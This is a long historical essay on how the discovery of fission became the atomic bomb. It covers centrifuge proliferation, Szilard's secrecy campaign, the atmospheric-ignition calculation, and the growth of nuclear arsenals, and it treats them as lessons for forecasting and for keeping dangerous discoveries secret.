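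But the discovery of fission was far from enough to build a bomb. Five countries had this knowledge, and four of them ended the war without a bomb. In the fifth, progress depended on how fast factories could produce the material. By mid-August 1945, the plants at Oak Ridge had produced enough uranium for a single bomb. Physicists could read about chain reactions from the spring of 1939, but this endangered nobody for most of the war.

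Both arguments are sound. The discovery determined the earliest date anyone could start, and politics and industry determined how long the work took. The work could have gone faster, but not by the full three slow years, since American and British scientists did essential research in that time. Popp and colleagues think a well-funded programme could have done this research much more quickly. If it had taken one year, followed by the same three years of construction, the first bomb would have been ready around the start of 1943, four years after the discovery.

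The wartime comparison is weaker evidence than "one success in five" suggests. Britain merged its programme with the American one in 1943, and Ord thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb during the war without British help. The Soviet Union was fighting off an invasion, and Japan was short of uranium. Only the United States tried to build a bomb on an industrial scale, and it succeeded. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only a chance of success below 5%.

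Lack of money did not stop Germany from building a bomb. It spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which Popp and colleagues consider about as heavy a burden on its economy as the Manhattan Project was on the American one. They believe a uranium bomb was still out of reach, but think Germany would have had a small chance of making a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started an aggressive programme by about mid-1940.

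The war also distorted the timing. It made the United States willing to pay for several methods at once, most of which it would not have needed if it could have waited. In peacetime a government would probably have spent less, but its scientists would not have had to divide their time between the bomb and projects such as radar, and they could have published their mistakes for others to correct. Nobody knows which effect would have been larger. Another weakness of Ord's grades is that he based them partly on how many of the five programmes failed at each step, so they describe what happened in this case and cannot independently explain it. Ord advises comparing the bomb with other urgent projects, such as radar, the space race and the sequencing of the human genome.

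### When the barrier falls

Few countries could afford to copy the factories at Oak Ridge, and this protected the world for a time. That protection depended on there being no cheaper way to enrich uranium, and the Americans were already studying one during the war. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. According to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), the Americans at first preferred this method, and in 1941 they gave it nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through very fine membranes. But the machines kept breaking down. According to a US Department of Energy history, the project's leaders passed over centrifuges in November 1942, when they chose which full-scale plants to build, and in January 1944 Groves refused to extend the work.

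In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe, Max Steenbeck and other scientists captured by the Soviet Union solved the centrifuge's mechanical problems. Centrifuges became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods, according to Ord. Wellerstein summarises research by R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear security, who found that the solutions were minor and that engineers had known most of the techniques since around 1900. Kemp concludes that centrifuges were feasible during the war and that the Americans had settled on a poor design too early. Wellerstein calls this conclusion bold because it contradicts the "superiority myth" he finds throughout work on the Manhattan Project. The project tried many methods but usually gave each to one laboratory under one leader, so one person's mistake could end work on a method.

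The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of diffusion and centrifuge plants. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people, covered forty-four acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and make enough uranium for one bomb a year. This jump in usable capability did not depend on a new discovery in physics.

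The American government saw the danger quickly. Burr (2015), an analyst at the National Security Archive, describes a secret study from February 1960 by Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge. The study concluded that a small hidden plant would not be very difficult to build. It estimated that an advanced industrial country would need about five years to produce weapons material, and that a country with little industry would need about eight years and some foreign help. It also noted that nobody was known to have run even two connected centrifuges, though the company expected engineers to solve this. Time's *Atoms at Retail* warned that Mao, Castro or Nasser might soon have a bomb.

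The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands then agreed to keep their latest centrifuge research secret. John McCone, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that this would work but thought it "worth trying". About fifteen years later the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole the technology, and his network later supplied Iran. The secrecy lasted longer than the five years von Neumann had allowed for military science, but other countries were making progress without theft.

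Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make the machines. A state must still be able to run a research programme, which he thinks Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do.

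Of Time's three leaders, only Mao got a bomb. Kemp says that most countries able to build nuclear weapons, including Italy and Sweden, have not done so. He attributes this mainly to their security and economic ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and to a widespread belief that responsible states do without them. The capability therefore spread much further than the weapons did. This is reassuring about governments, which have alliances and trade to lose, but it is little evidence about how the small groups that worry Bostrom would behave.

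### Hiding a programme and finding one

Kemp also warns that centrifuge plants are very hard to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, compare technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, such as 3D printing and AI, with those that help others find out, such as better satellites. Their index is P − D, where P is a state's ability to hide a programme and D is the ability of others to detect it. They set P at 20 and D at 50 today, so the index starts at −30, which favours detection. They expect commercial products to drive P up along an S-shaped curve. They expect D to rise in occasional steps after crises, as it did when inspectors gained wider powers following the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

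Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. They chose the starting values themselves, and the results depend heavily on the assumed rate of growth. If D stays at 50, P overtakes it in about 16 months when P doubles every year, but in about six and a half years when P doubles every five years. No one has measured how fast the ability to hide a programme grows, or whether it grows exponentially at all.

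Allison and Herzog also discuss an objection from another researcher, Montgomery, that states may struggle to use new technologies in their nuclear programmes. Complicated equipment, weak institutions and a lack of tacit knowledge (skill learned only through practice) have slowed such programmes before. They reply that AI is different because it is in general commercial use, so most states will already have people who can work with it, and because it may supply some of the missing expertise itself. In Ord's terms, AI would provide insight and perhaps some of the skill that grind requires, but a state would still have to obtain uranium and build and run the plant.

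Nine states have nuclear weapons today. If Kemp is right that nearly all the others could make centrifuges, easier concealment would matter most for a government that already wants a bomb and holds back only because it fears being caught. We can't tell from the index or the wartime history how many such governments there are.

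## History: what scientists foresaw and what they kept secret

The wartime programmes needed money and factories, which no government would commit until physicists told it that a bomb was possible. Some physicists had foreseen the danger years earlier. A few of them tried to keep the knowledge from Germany, first by private agreement and later with the government's help.

### "Moonshine" and "ten per cent"

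Rutherford kept calling nuclear power "moonshine" until he died in 1937, though he may not have believed it. According to Ord, Rutherford warned a minister in the War Office that he had "a strong hunch" nuclear energy might one day have a decisive effect on war. Some people think he dismissed the idea in public to discourage research. Either way, the leading expert's public statements misled anyone who relied on them.

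Szilard was right about the chain reaction, but his colleagues had good reason to doubt him. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the idea, and Wellerstein examines the application on his blog, Restricted Data. In its main example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and releases a single neutron, which a beryllium nucleus then absorbs, releasing another bound pair. Nobody had observed such pairs, and the chain would never grow because each reaction would lead to only one more. In a second example, beryllium turns one neutron into two, which would make the chain grow, but this reaction consumes energy.

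Wellerstein concludes that Szilard's patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) cites Grace's finding that Szilard's amendments of mid-1934 covered the critical mass and the potential for explosives. Both accounts can be right, because Szilard understood what a growing chain reaction would do but knew of no material that could sustain one. The War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to do so in 1936, after Szilard wrote that the process could contribute to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

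When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he asked Fermi, by then also in New York, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi why, and Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if people might die of it.

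Szilard and Fermi differed mainly over what to do about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes Szilard's recollection that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions. The later success of the chain reaction doesn't by itself show that the 10% estimate was wrong.

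### Tons or pounds

In early 1939, many physicists who doubted that an atomic bomb was feasible imagined one made from several tons of natural uranium. Weart writes that they were entirely correct to think nobody would build such a bomb for many years, if ever. But they had not seriously considered separating a large amount of uranium-235, and nobody had yet discovered plutonium.

*Don't Worry*, a blog post by the researcher Anders Sandberg, describes how this reassurance reached the public. In 1940 a writer named Harrington told readers of *Scientific American* about a French experiment in which a chain reaction in uranium under water died out because the neutrons were moving too fast to split many more nuclei. He reported that most scientists thought this was probably true in general. Sandberg points out that engineers could deliberately change the conditions, either by slowing the neutrons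 or by using a material that fast neutrons split easily. Frisch and Peierls had secretly worked out the second method a few months earlier.

The main forecasts of the bomb's size and cost compare with the outcome as follows:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Francis Perrin, Paris, 1939: critical mass of 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a neutron reflector | Less than about 26 kg of uranium-235 in the Hiroshima design, with a reflector |
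| Frisch and Peierls, 1940: "something like a pound or two" of uranium-235 | The same |
| MAUD report, 1941: a bomb with 10 kg of uranium-235 would equal 3,600 tons of TNT | About 51 kg, equal to about 13,000 tons |
| MAUD report, 1941: a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million | At least $870 million, for about six bombs a year |
| Vannevar Bush, 1942: $400 million in total, with bomb production starting around the beginning of 1945 | About $2 billion, with the first bomb in July 1945 |

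Bush's figures come from Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, and Ord gives all the others. Bush ran American military research, and the MAUD report was the British study that the American committee's head had filed away. Ord says Perrin's estimate was for uranium-235, but it makes more sense as an estimate for natural uranium, which Weart says physicists had in mind.

The MAUD report was roughly right about the size of the explosion. It implied about 360 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium-235, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 250. But its estimate of the cost of a uranium-235 plant was more than 40 times too low. The American plants made about three times as much uranium-235 a year as the British had planned for, so for equal output the estimate was about 14 times too low.

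Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was probably at least 20 times too low, but it was much more useful than Perrin's because it made a bomb look practical. Wellerstein told Grace that by 1941 the American committee thought a bomb would probably take too much effort to build during the war. But the British report persuaded Bush and others that building one might not be very hard for the United States. The forecast that did most to start the Manhattan Project greatly understated its cost, and an accurate one might have persuaded fewer people.

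### Whether the air would burn

In the summer of 1942, American physicists led by Oppenheimer and Edward Teller were studying whether a fission bomb could ignite a fusion bomb, which gets its energy from joining light nuclei. Teller realised that the heat might also fuse nuclei in the air or the sea, in a reaction that could spread around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this. According to Ord, the physicists immediately did more calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not spread.

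German scientists considered a similar danger from fission. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled asking Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could always be kept under control and getting no final answer. Hitler sometimes joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the American calculation in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Sandberg dates to April 1946, nine months after the first test. A nuclear fire spreads through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Colliding nitrogen nuclei release energy, and the region loses it mainly through electrons, which radiate energy as they pass close to nuclei. Most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The safety factor is the ratio of losses to gains, and a fire dies out if this factor is above 1.

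The three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they treated every direct collision between nitrogen nuclei as a reaction and assumed each reaction released the most energy possible. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the safety factor fell quickly as the air got hotter. It was down to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees, which they found disquieting.

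No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. The fire would have needed a hot region roughly 100 metres across, and heating the nuclei in it would have taken the energy from splitting about a thousand tonnes of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb split less than a kilogram. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) explains that even with a bomb of over 1,000 cubic metres, hot electrons would lose further energy by colliding with light, which would stop the reaction. The physicists still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and they had few measurements to support it.

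### How far to trust the calculation

The people involved later disagreed about how much risk had remained. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability and said that ignition was "simply impossible".

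A comparison of energy gains and losses gives a ratio, and nobody can turn a ratio of 1.6 into three chances in a million by physics alone. If Compton did give that figure, it probably expressed how much he trusted the calculation. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg show how to include this kind of doubt in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then:

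P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, and the second is the risk if it is flawed. Suppose Bethe was right that a sound argument implies no risk, which makes the first term zero. If the argument has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignition, the total risk is 1 in 100,000. That is more than three times Compton's limit. To stay within the limit, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 3,300.

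Ord doubts that the chance of a serious error in the ignition calculation was below 1%. He cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, whose designers overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope to the yield. They had spent much longer on that calculation than on the ignition problem, and by then they knew more about fusion.

Castle Bravo is good evidence that experts can miss an important reaction, but it is weaker evidence about the safety of the first bomb test. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted an accurate prediction, so an error could make their estimate too high or too low. Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately overstated the danger, so many possible errors would not have changed their conclusion. An error outside their assumptions, such as a reaction they had not thought of, could still have undermined it.

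The physicists could also have arranged better checks. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculation, and the scientists had a strong motive to find the bomb safe. Ord suggests that one group could have argued as strongly as possible against the test, while another worked on the problem independently.

In 1999, media reports suggested that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth. Two groups of physicists tried to show that similar collisions had already happened in nature without causing a disaster. Busza and colleagues argued that cosmic rays had bombarded the Moon without destroying it. From this they calculated an upper limit on the risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. Dar and colleagues used the frequency of exploding stars to set a limit of 2 in 100 million, which they called "safe and stringent".

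Arguments from nature reduce P(X | not A) in the formula because they do not depend entirely on the theory they are checking. But even a small upper limit on risk can allow many expected deaths. Kent calculated that Dar and colleagues' limit would allow 120 over ten years, and no one would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. He suggested a limit of one in a quadrillion a year, or far lower if future generations count, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help set such limits in advance.

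### Szilard's campaign for silence

Szilard had thought about secrecy since at least 1935, when he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart writes that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he wanted to profit from his patents, and disliked secrecy in science.

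After the discovery of fission, physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible only if a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons. In early February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might need to withhold results on this question, and promised to cable if they agreed to do so. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea and published their first evidence that fission releases neutrons.

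Fermi's and Szilard's groups found the same thing in New York and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Teller urged Fermi to withhold them. Fermi thought science depended on open publication, but he accepted being outvoted two to one and asked the journal to delay the papers.

The French paper in *Nature* then convinced Fermi that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission. His friends cabled Paris and proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but have the journals delay printing them. The British physicists they approached and a rival group in Washington agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went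 along with it.

Joliot-Curie refused, for several reasons according to Weart. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group needed recognition to raise money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would keep such an agreement, or that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia University were behind the plan. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

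On 22 April, the French reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but even that made a chain reaction look possible. By the time the Germans held their secret meeting on fission a week later, the American papers had also appeared.

Szilard's campaign became more effective after this defeat. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. That May, the physicist Louis Turner asked Szilard whether to publish a paper on making what we now call plutonium. Szilard saw that plutonium would remove the need to separate isotopes, and Turner agreed to delay publication. Glenn Seaborg's group later discovered plutonium and sent its results to the *Physical Review*, but according to Bernstein's *Secrets*, they did not appear until after the war.

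### What the silence gave away

Secrecy can reveal that there is something to hide. According to Ord, Soviet scientists realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because well-known physicists and chemists had stopped publishing in the journals. The most famous case came in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American work on fission was no longer being published and wrote to Stalin about it. Harrington reported in 1940 that news of German fission research had also stopped for some months in 1939, which made people suspect military censorship.

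Deleting a sentence from a published report could reveal a secret. In August 1945, the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of the atomic bomb project, to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

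The most valuable secret was that a bomb could work. Before Hiroshima, no government could be sure that spending a fortune would produce a weapon. The explosion removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. Once the United States had used the bomb, secrecy about its design could not have prevented this expansion. The Soviets already had much of the design through spies, which historians often estimate saved them one to two years.

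Published results sometimes had little effect because rivals overlooked them. Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice them. The Americans who discovered neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, published their work the same year, to the dismay of other scientists. Ord writes that the Soviets found the paper only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium.

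### Why someone usually publishes

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 such cases, 179 of which involved two discoverers. He thought many discoveries seem unique only because other scientists drop their own work when they read that someone has beaten them to it. We can't use either list to estimate what share of all discoveries someone else would soon have made, because both include only discoveries that more than one person did make.

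Fermi's group began splitting uranium atoms in 1934, but nobody recognised it for over four years. Once fission was public, three physicists independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week. Szilard could have kept his idea of a chain reaction to himself for years before 1939, but afterwards his silence made little difference. Keeping fission itself secret would have been more effective, but Hahn published it almost immediately, before anyone had worked out that it could lead to a bomb.

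The unilateralist's curse applies again here, because one group may publish a dangerous discovery even when most scientists want to wait. Suppose ten groups make the same discovery, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that they all stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. To reduce that to 10%, each group's chance of publishing would have to be about 1%.

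The groups could pool their judgements or vote, a remedy Ord describes from a paper by Bostrom and two colleagues. If the ten groups publish only when at least six are in favour, the chance of publication falls to about 1 in 7,000. Fermi followed this rule when he accepted the vote in New York, but Joliot-Curie had no part in it and no reason to feel bound by it. Voting can also suppress a useful discovery if most of the voters overestimate the danger.

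The calculation assumes that each group decides independently, but the physicists of 1939 were also guessing what their rivals would do. Only the groups in Paris and New York were doing experiments to measure the neutrons, but Weart found that both Fermi and the French thought laboratories everywhere were racing to do so. An agreement was therefore more feasible than the physicists believed, at least for a few months, but their fear of being beaten made it harder to reach.

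### Whether the delay was worth having

Grace examined Szilard's efforts in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions and notes that nobody had independently vetted them. She found that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military. Szilard's later campaign probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events might have gone, but it may have made little difference in practice because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

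Wellerstein also thinks the patent achieved little beyond keeping Szilard interested, which prepared him to recognise what fission meant. He considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution. It led physicists to think about security and to create their first serious system for reviewing papers before publication, which later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. He doubts that the letter Szilard and Einstein sent to Roosevelt changed when the bomb was completed. Grace summarises the campaign as largely ending with Joliot-Curie's refusal, but Weart writes that physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete more than a year later.

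The benefit of each secret depended on how soon a rival made the same discovery. The Germans worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, two months after Turner wrote to Szilard, so withholding his paper gained little time against them. The Soviets learned of it only in 1943, through spies, a delay of nearly three years, although they might have overlooked Turner's paper as they overlooked the one on neptunium. Ord thinks that Fermi's silence about graphite probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water. Park and colleagues found that German graphite was in fact too impure, which makes this less certain, but the Germans could have learned from Fermi's results that purer graphite was worth looking for.

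A few years' delay in a discovery can matter a great deal when a war is coming. If physicists had recognised fission in 1934 and a bomb had taken the same six and a half years, someone might have had one in 1941. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad that he had not started his search for a chain reaction in Britain, because his work might have led to Germany getting the bomb first. Weart writes that Szilard did search there and had not quite reached uranium when Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission. On Weart's account, the delay was luck, because Szilard was trying to find the reaction as quickly as he could.

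Secrecy also caused problems. Physicists in different countries could not correct one another's mistakes, and the Americans and British did not know how little progress Germany was making. Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, but by mid-1943 some leading American scientists feared that it might use radioactive material from one to poison Allied food. They began theoretical work on similar weapons and identified which isotopes would be most effective, then stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

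## History: how quickly the bomb changed security

Before August 1945, American aircraft had already burned large parts of Japan's cities with ordinary incendiaries. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official 1946 study, air attacks destroyed about 40% of the built-up area of 66 cities, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Explosive power per kilogram jumped with the first atomic bomb, but people in Japanese cities were already in great danger from the air.

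### Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The deadliest conventional raid was the firebombing of Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945, which involved 334 B-29 bombers, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In the table, the deaths and shares come from *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2014), the areas from the Strategic Bombing Survey, and the explosive power of the atomic bombs from Ord.

| | Tokyo | Hiroshima | Nagasaki |
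|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the attack | 334 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Bombs | 1,667 tons of incendiaries | One, equal to about 13,000 tons of TNT | One, equal to about 21,000 tons of TNT |
| Area destroyed, square miles | 15 | Over 4 | About 2 |
| Deaths | 80,000 to over 100,000 | 90,000 to 160,000 | 39,000 to 80,000 |
| Share of the city's people killed | At most 2% | 26 to 46% | 15 to 30% |

The three death tolls are similar, so many writers treat the atomic bomb as a more efficient form of firebombing. Wellerstein agrees with them about the intention, since both kinds of raid targeted civilians, but thinks they underestimate the weapon. Tokyo had about five million people, and Hiroshima had about 345,000. Even in the districts the bombers targeted, the Tokyo raid killed no more than 7% of the residents.

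Wellerstein also estimated what the Hiroshima bomb would have done to Tokyo. He combined a 1940 map of the city's population density with the death rates recorded at each distance from the explosion in Hiroshima. A bomb on the centre of the area that burned in March would have destroyed about 5 square miles and killed between 213,000 and 344,000 people. If it had fallen one kilometre to the north-west, it would have killed up to 381,000. He calls the estimate rough because it ignores differences in building type and time of day, and whether a firestorm would have formed in the same way.

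The bomb killed so many people partly because it came as a surprise. People could hear hundreds of bombers coming and run, and later fire raids killed far fewer people than the first. A single raid destroyed 47% of Yokohama, a city of 900,000, but killed fewer than 5,000. Nobody in Hiroshima took shelter from a few aircraft that looked like a routine flight. In Nagasaki, tunnels dug into the hillsides had room for roughly 100,000 people, but only about 400 were inside. Everyone who was away from the entrances survived, even almost directly under the explosion.

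The largest change was that an attack needed far fewer aircraft. The Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that matching the damage and casualties with conventional bombs would have taken 220 B-29s at Hiroshima and 125 at Nagasaki. But the United States had very few atomic bombs. Ord cites estimates from shortly after the war that the factories could supply about six uranium bombs and 10 to 12 plutonium bombs a year. If each bomb replaced 220 bomber flights, a year's output would have replaced at most 4,000. B-29s had made 1,595 flights in ten days in March 1945, and at that rate they could have made 4,000 in less than four weeks. In 1945 the bomb therefore added little to the total destruction that the United States could inflict on a country whose air defences had collapsed.

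### What ended the war

Ord thinks the bomb's most remarkable military effect was on morale. The Strategic Bombing Survey found a more limited effect among ordinary Japanese people. Just before the surrender, 68% believed Japan could not win, and over half of them gave conventional air attack as the main reason. Outside Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many people were too far away or knew too little about atomic energy for the news to change their minds.

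The bomb had more influence on the government. Three of the six members of Japan's inner war council were ready to accept the Allied terms. The other three wanted conditions, even after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Soviet declaration of war. The prime minister used the fear of further atomic attacks to bring the Emperor into the discussion, and the Emperor decided to surrender.

The survey's staff concluded that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered by the end of 1945, even without the bomb, a Soviet attack or an invasion. They had interviewed the surviving leaders and documented the collapse of Japanese industry. But "certainly" is too strong, because half the council was still holding out after both bombs. Ord considers it unclear whether the Soviet invasion alone would have been enough.

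The surrender may also have shaped how people saw the bomb. In *Five Days in August* (2007), the historian Michael Gordin argues that many American officers and officials had regarded it as one powerful weapon among others and had expected to drop more. In his account, they came to see it as a different kind of weapon only after Japan surrendered within days of the second bomb and they credited the bomb with ending the war. The production schedule fits this account, since the next plutonium bomb was due about ten days after Nagasaki and another about ten days after that.

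Some people had thought the weapon special much earlier. Frisch and Peierls described nuclear deterrence in 1940, five years before anyone had a bomb. They wrote that no effective shelter would be possible and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat to use a similar one. In June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists warned in the Franck report of a costly arms race. On 10 August, five days before the surrender announcement, President Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped further atomic attacks because he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people. Gordin's argument is therefore stronger for military planners than for the scientists or the president. If he is right about the planners, a political event changed their view of the bomb, and that view might have changed more slowly if Japan had fought on.

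The bomb changed security quickly once the war was over. By September 1945, American officers were discussing how many bombs the country would need. A memo from that month in the Manhattan Engineer District's files, apparently by General Groves, called the proposed number "excessive" because an attacker could put a city out of action without destroying all of it.

### From two bombs to tens of thousands

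The American arsenal grew much more slowly than fear of the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the yearly number of American warheads up to 1961 and their total explosive power in megatons (millions of tons of TNT). The last column shows the average power per warhead, in thousands of tons.

| Year | Warheads | Total megatons | Average per warhead, thousand tons |
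|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 59 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 199 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 1,189 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3,165 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,099 |

Independent estimates for the early years are higher than the official figures. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* lists 110 warheads for 1948, over twice the official number. By either count, the United States had a small stockpile during the first three years of its monopoly.

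According to the Strategic Bombing Survey, the bombs dropped in the European theatre and by the Allies in the Pacific during the Second World War weighed about 3.4 million tons in all. The total explosive yield of the American nuclear arsenal passed 3.4 megatons, equivalent to 3.4 million tons of TNT, in 1949, more than ten years after the discovery of fission. By 1957 it was over 5,000 times that figure.

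Most of this growth came from fusion weapons. A fission bomb's power is limited because all its fissile material has to stay below the critical mass until firing, but designers can make a fusion weapon more powerful by adding fuel. The United States first tested a fusion device in 1952. Between 1954 and 1957, its arsenal gained about 17,200 megatons, or 84% of its 1960 peak.

Counting megatons exaggerates the rise in danger, because much of a large bomb's energy goes into destroying the same place more thoroughly. The radius of a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root of the explosive power Y, so the area grows as Y^(2/3). A bomb a thousand times as powerful flattens about a hundred times the area. Assuming every warhead had the average power for its year, the area that the American arsenal could flatten grew about 20-fold between 1954 and 1957, while its megatonnage grew 52-fold.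 That is still a sudden increase, but it came more than fifteen years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment and required a second invention as well as their discovery.

Ord gives these dates for the first five nuclear powers:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
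| Long-range missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

Some of the dates are debatable. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. Britain bought its Polaris missiles from the United States. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, but a successful test did not mean it had deployed any. NRDC estimates that in 1959 the United States had six warheads on intercontinental missiles and 7,000 for bombers.

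The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 also did not immediately threaten the survival of the United States. *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country* gives a world total of 304 warheads for 1950, of which the United States had 299, leaving about five for the Soviet Union. The Soviets had no aircraft that could easily carry these bombs to America and back, but the bombs were already a serious threat to Western Europe.

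Scientists raised the alarm before the arsenals grew. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes how the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists, used a clock to show how close it thought the world was to catastrophe. After the Soviet test, its editor moved the clock from seven minutes before midnight to three, and in 1953, after the first fusion tests, it was moved to two. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war with fusion bombs might end the human race. The clock shows only its keepers' opinions, but those changed within months of each test, while the arsenals took years to grow.

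The world's nuclear arsenals peaked in the mid-1980s. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the peak at more than 70,000 warheads, while The Diplomat (2013) puts it at almost 64,500. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates the total for January 2026 at 12,187. American megatonnage had been falling since 1960, but according to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), the Soviet total was considerably higher in the later Cold War.

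### Was there a nuclear revolution?

The strategist Bernard Brodie saw the consequences almost at once. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), he argued that the main purpose of armed forces would change from winning wars to preventing them. Even a country that struck first with atomic bombs could expect to suffer terribly if its enemy could strike back. Having more bombs would also lose much of its value. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country's economy, Brodie reasoned, an enemy with 6,000 would have little advantage over one with 2,000.

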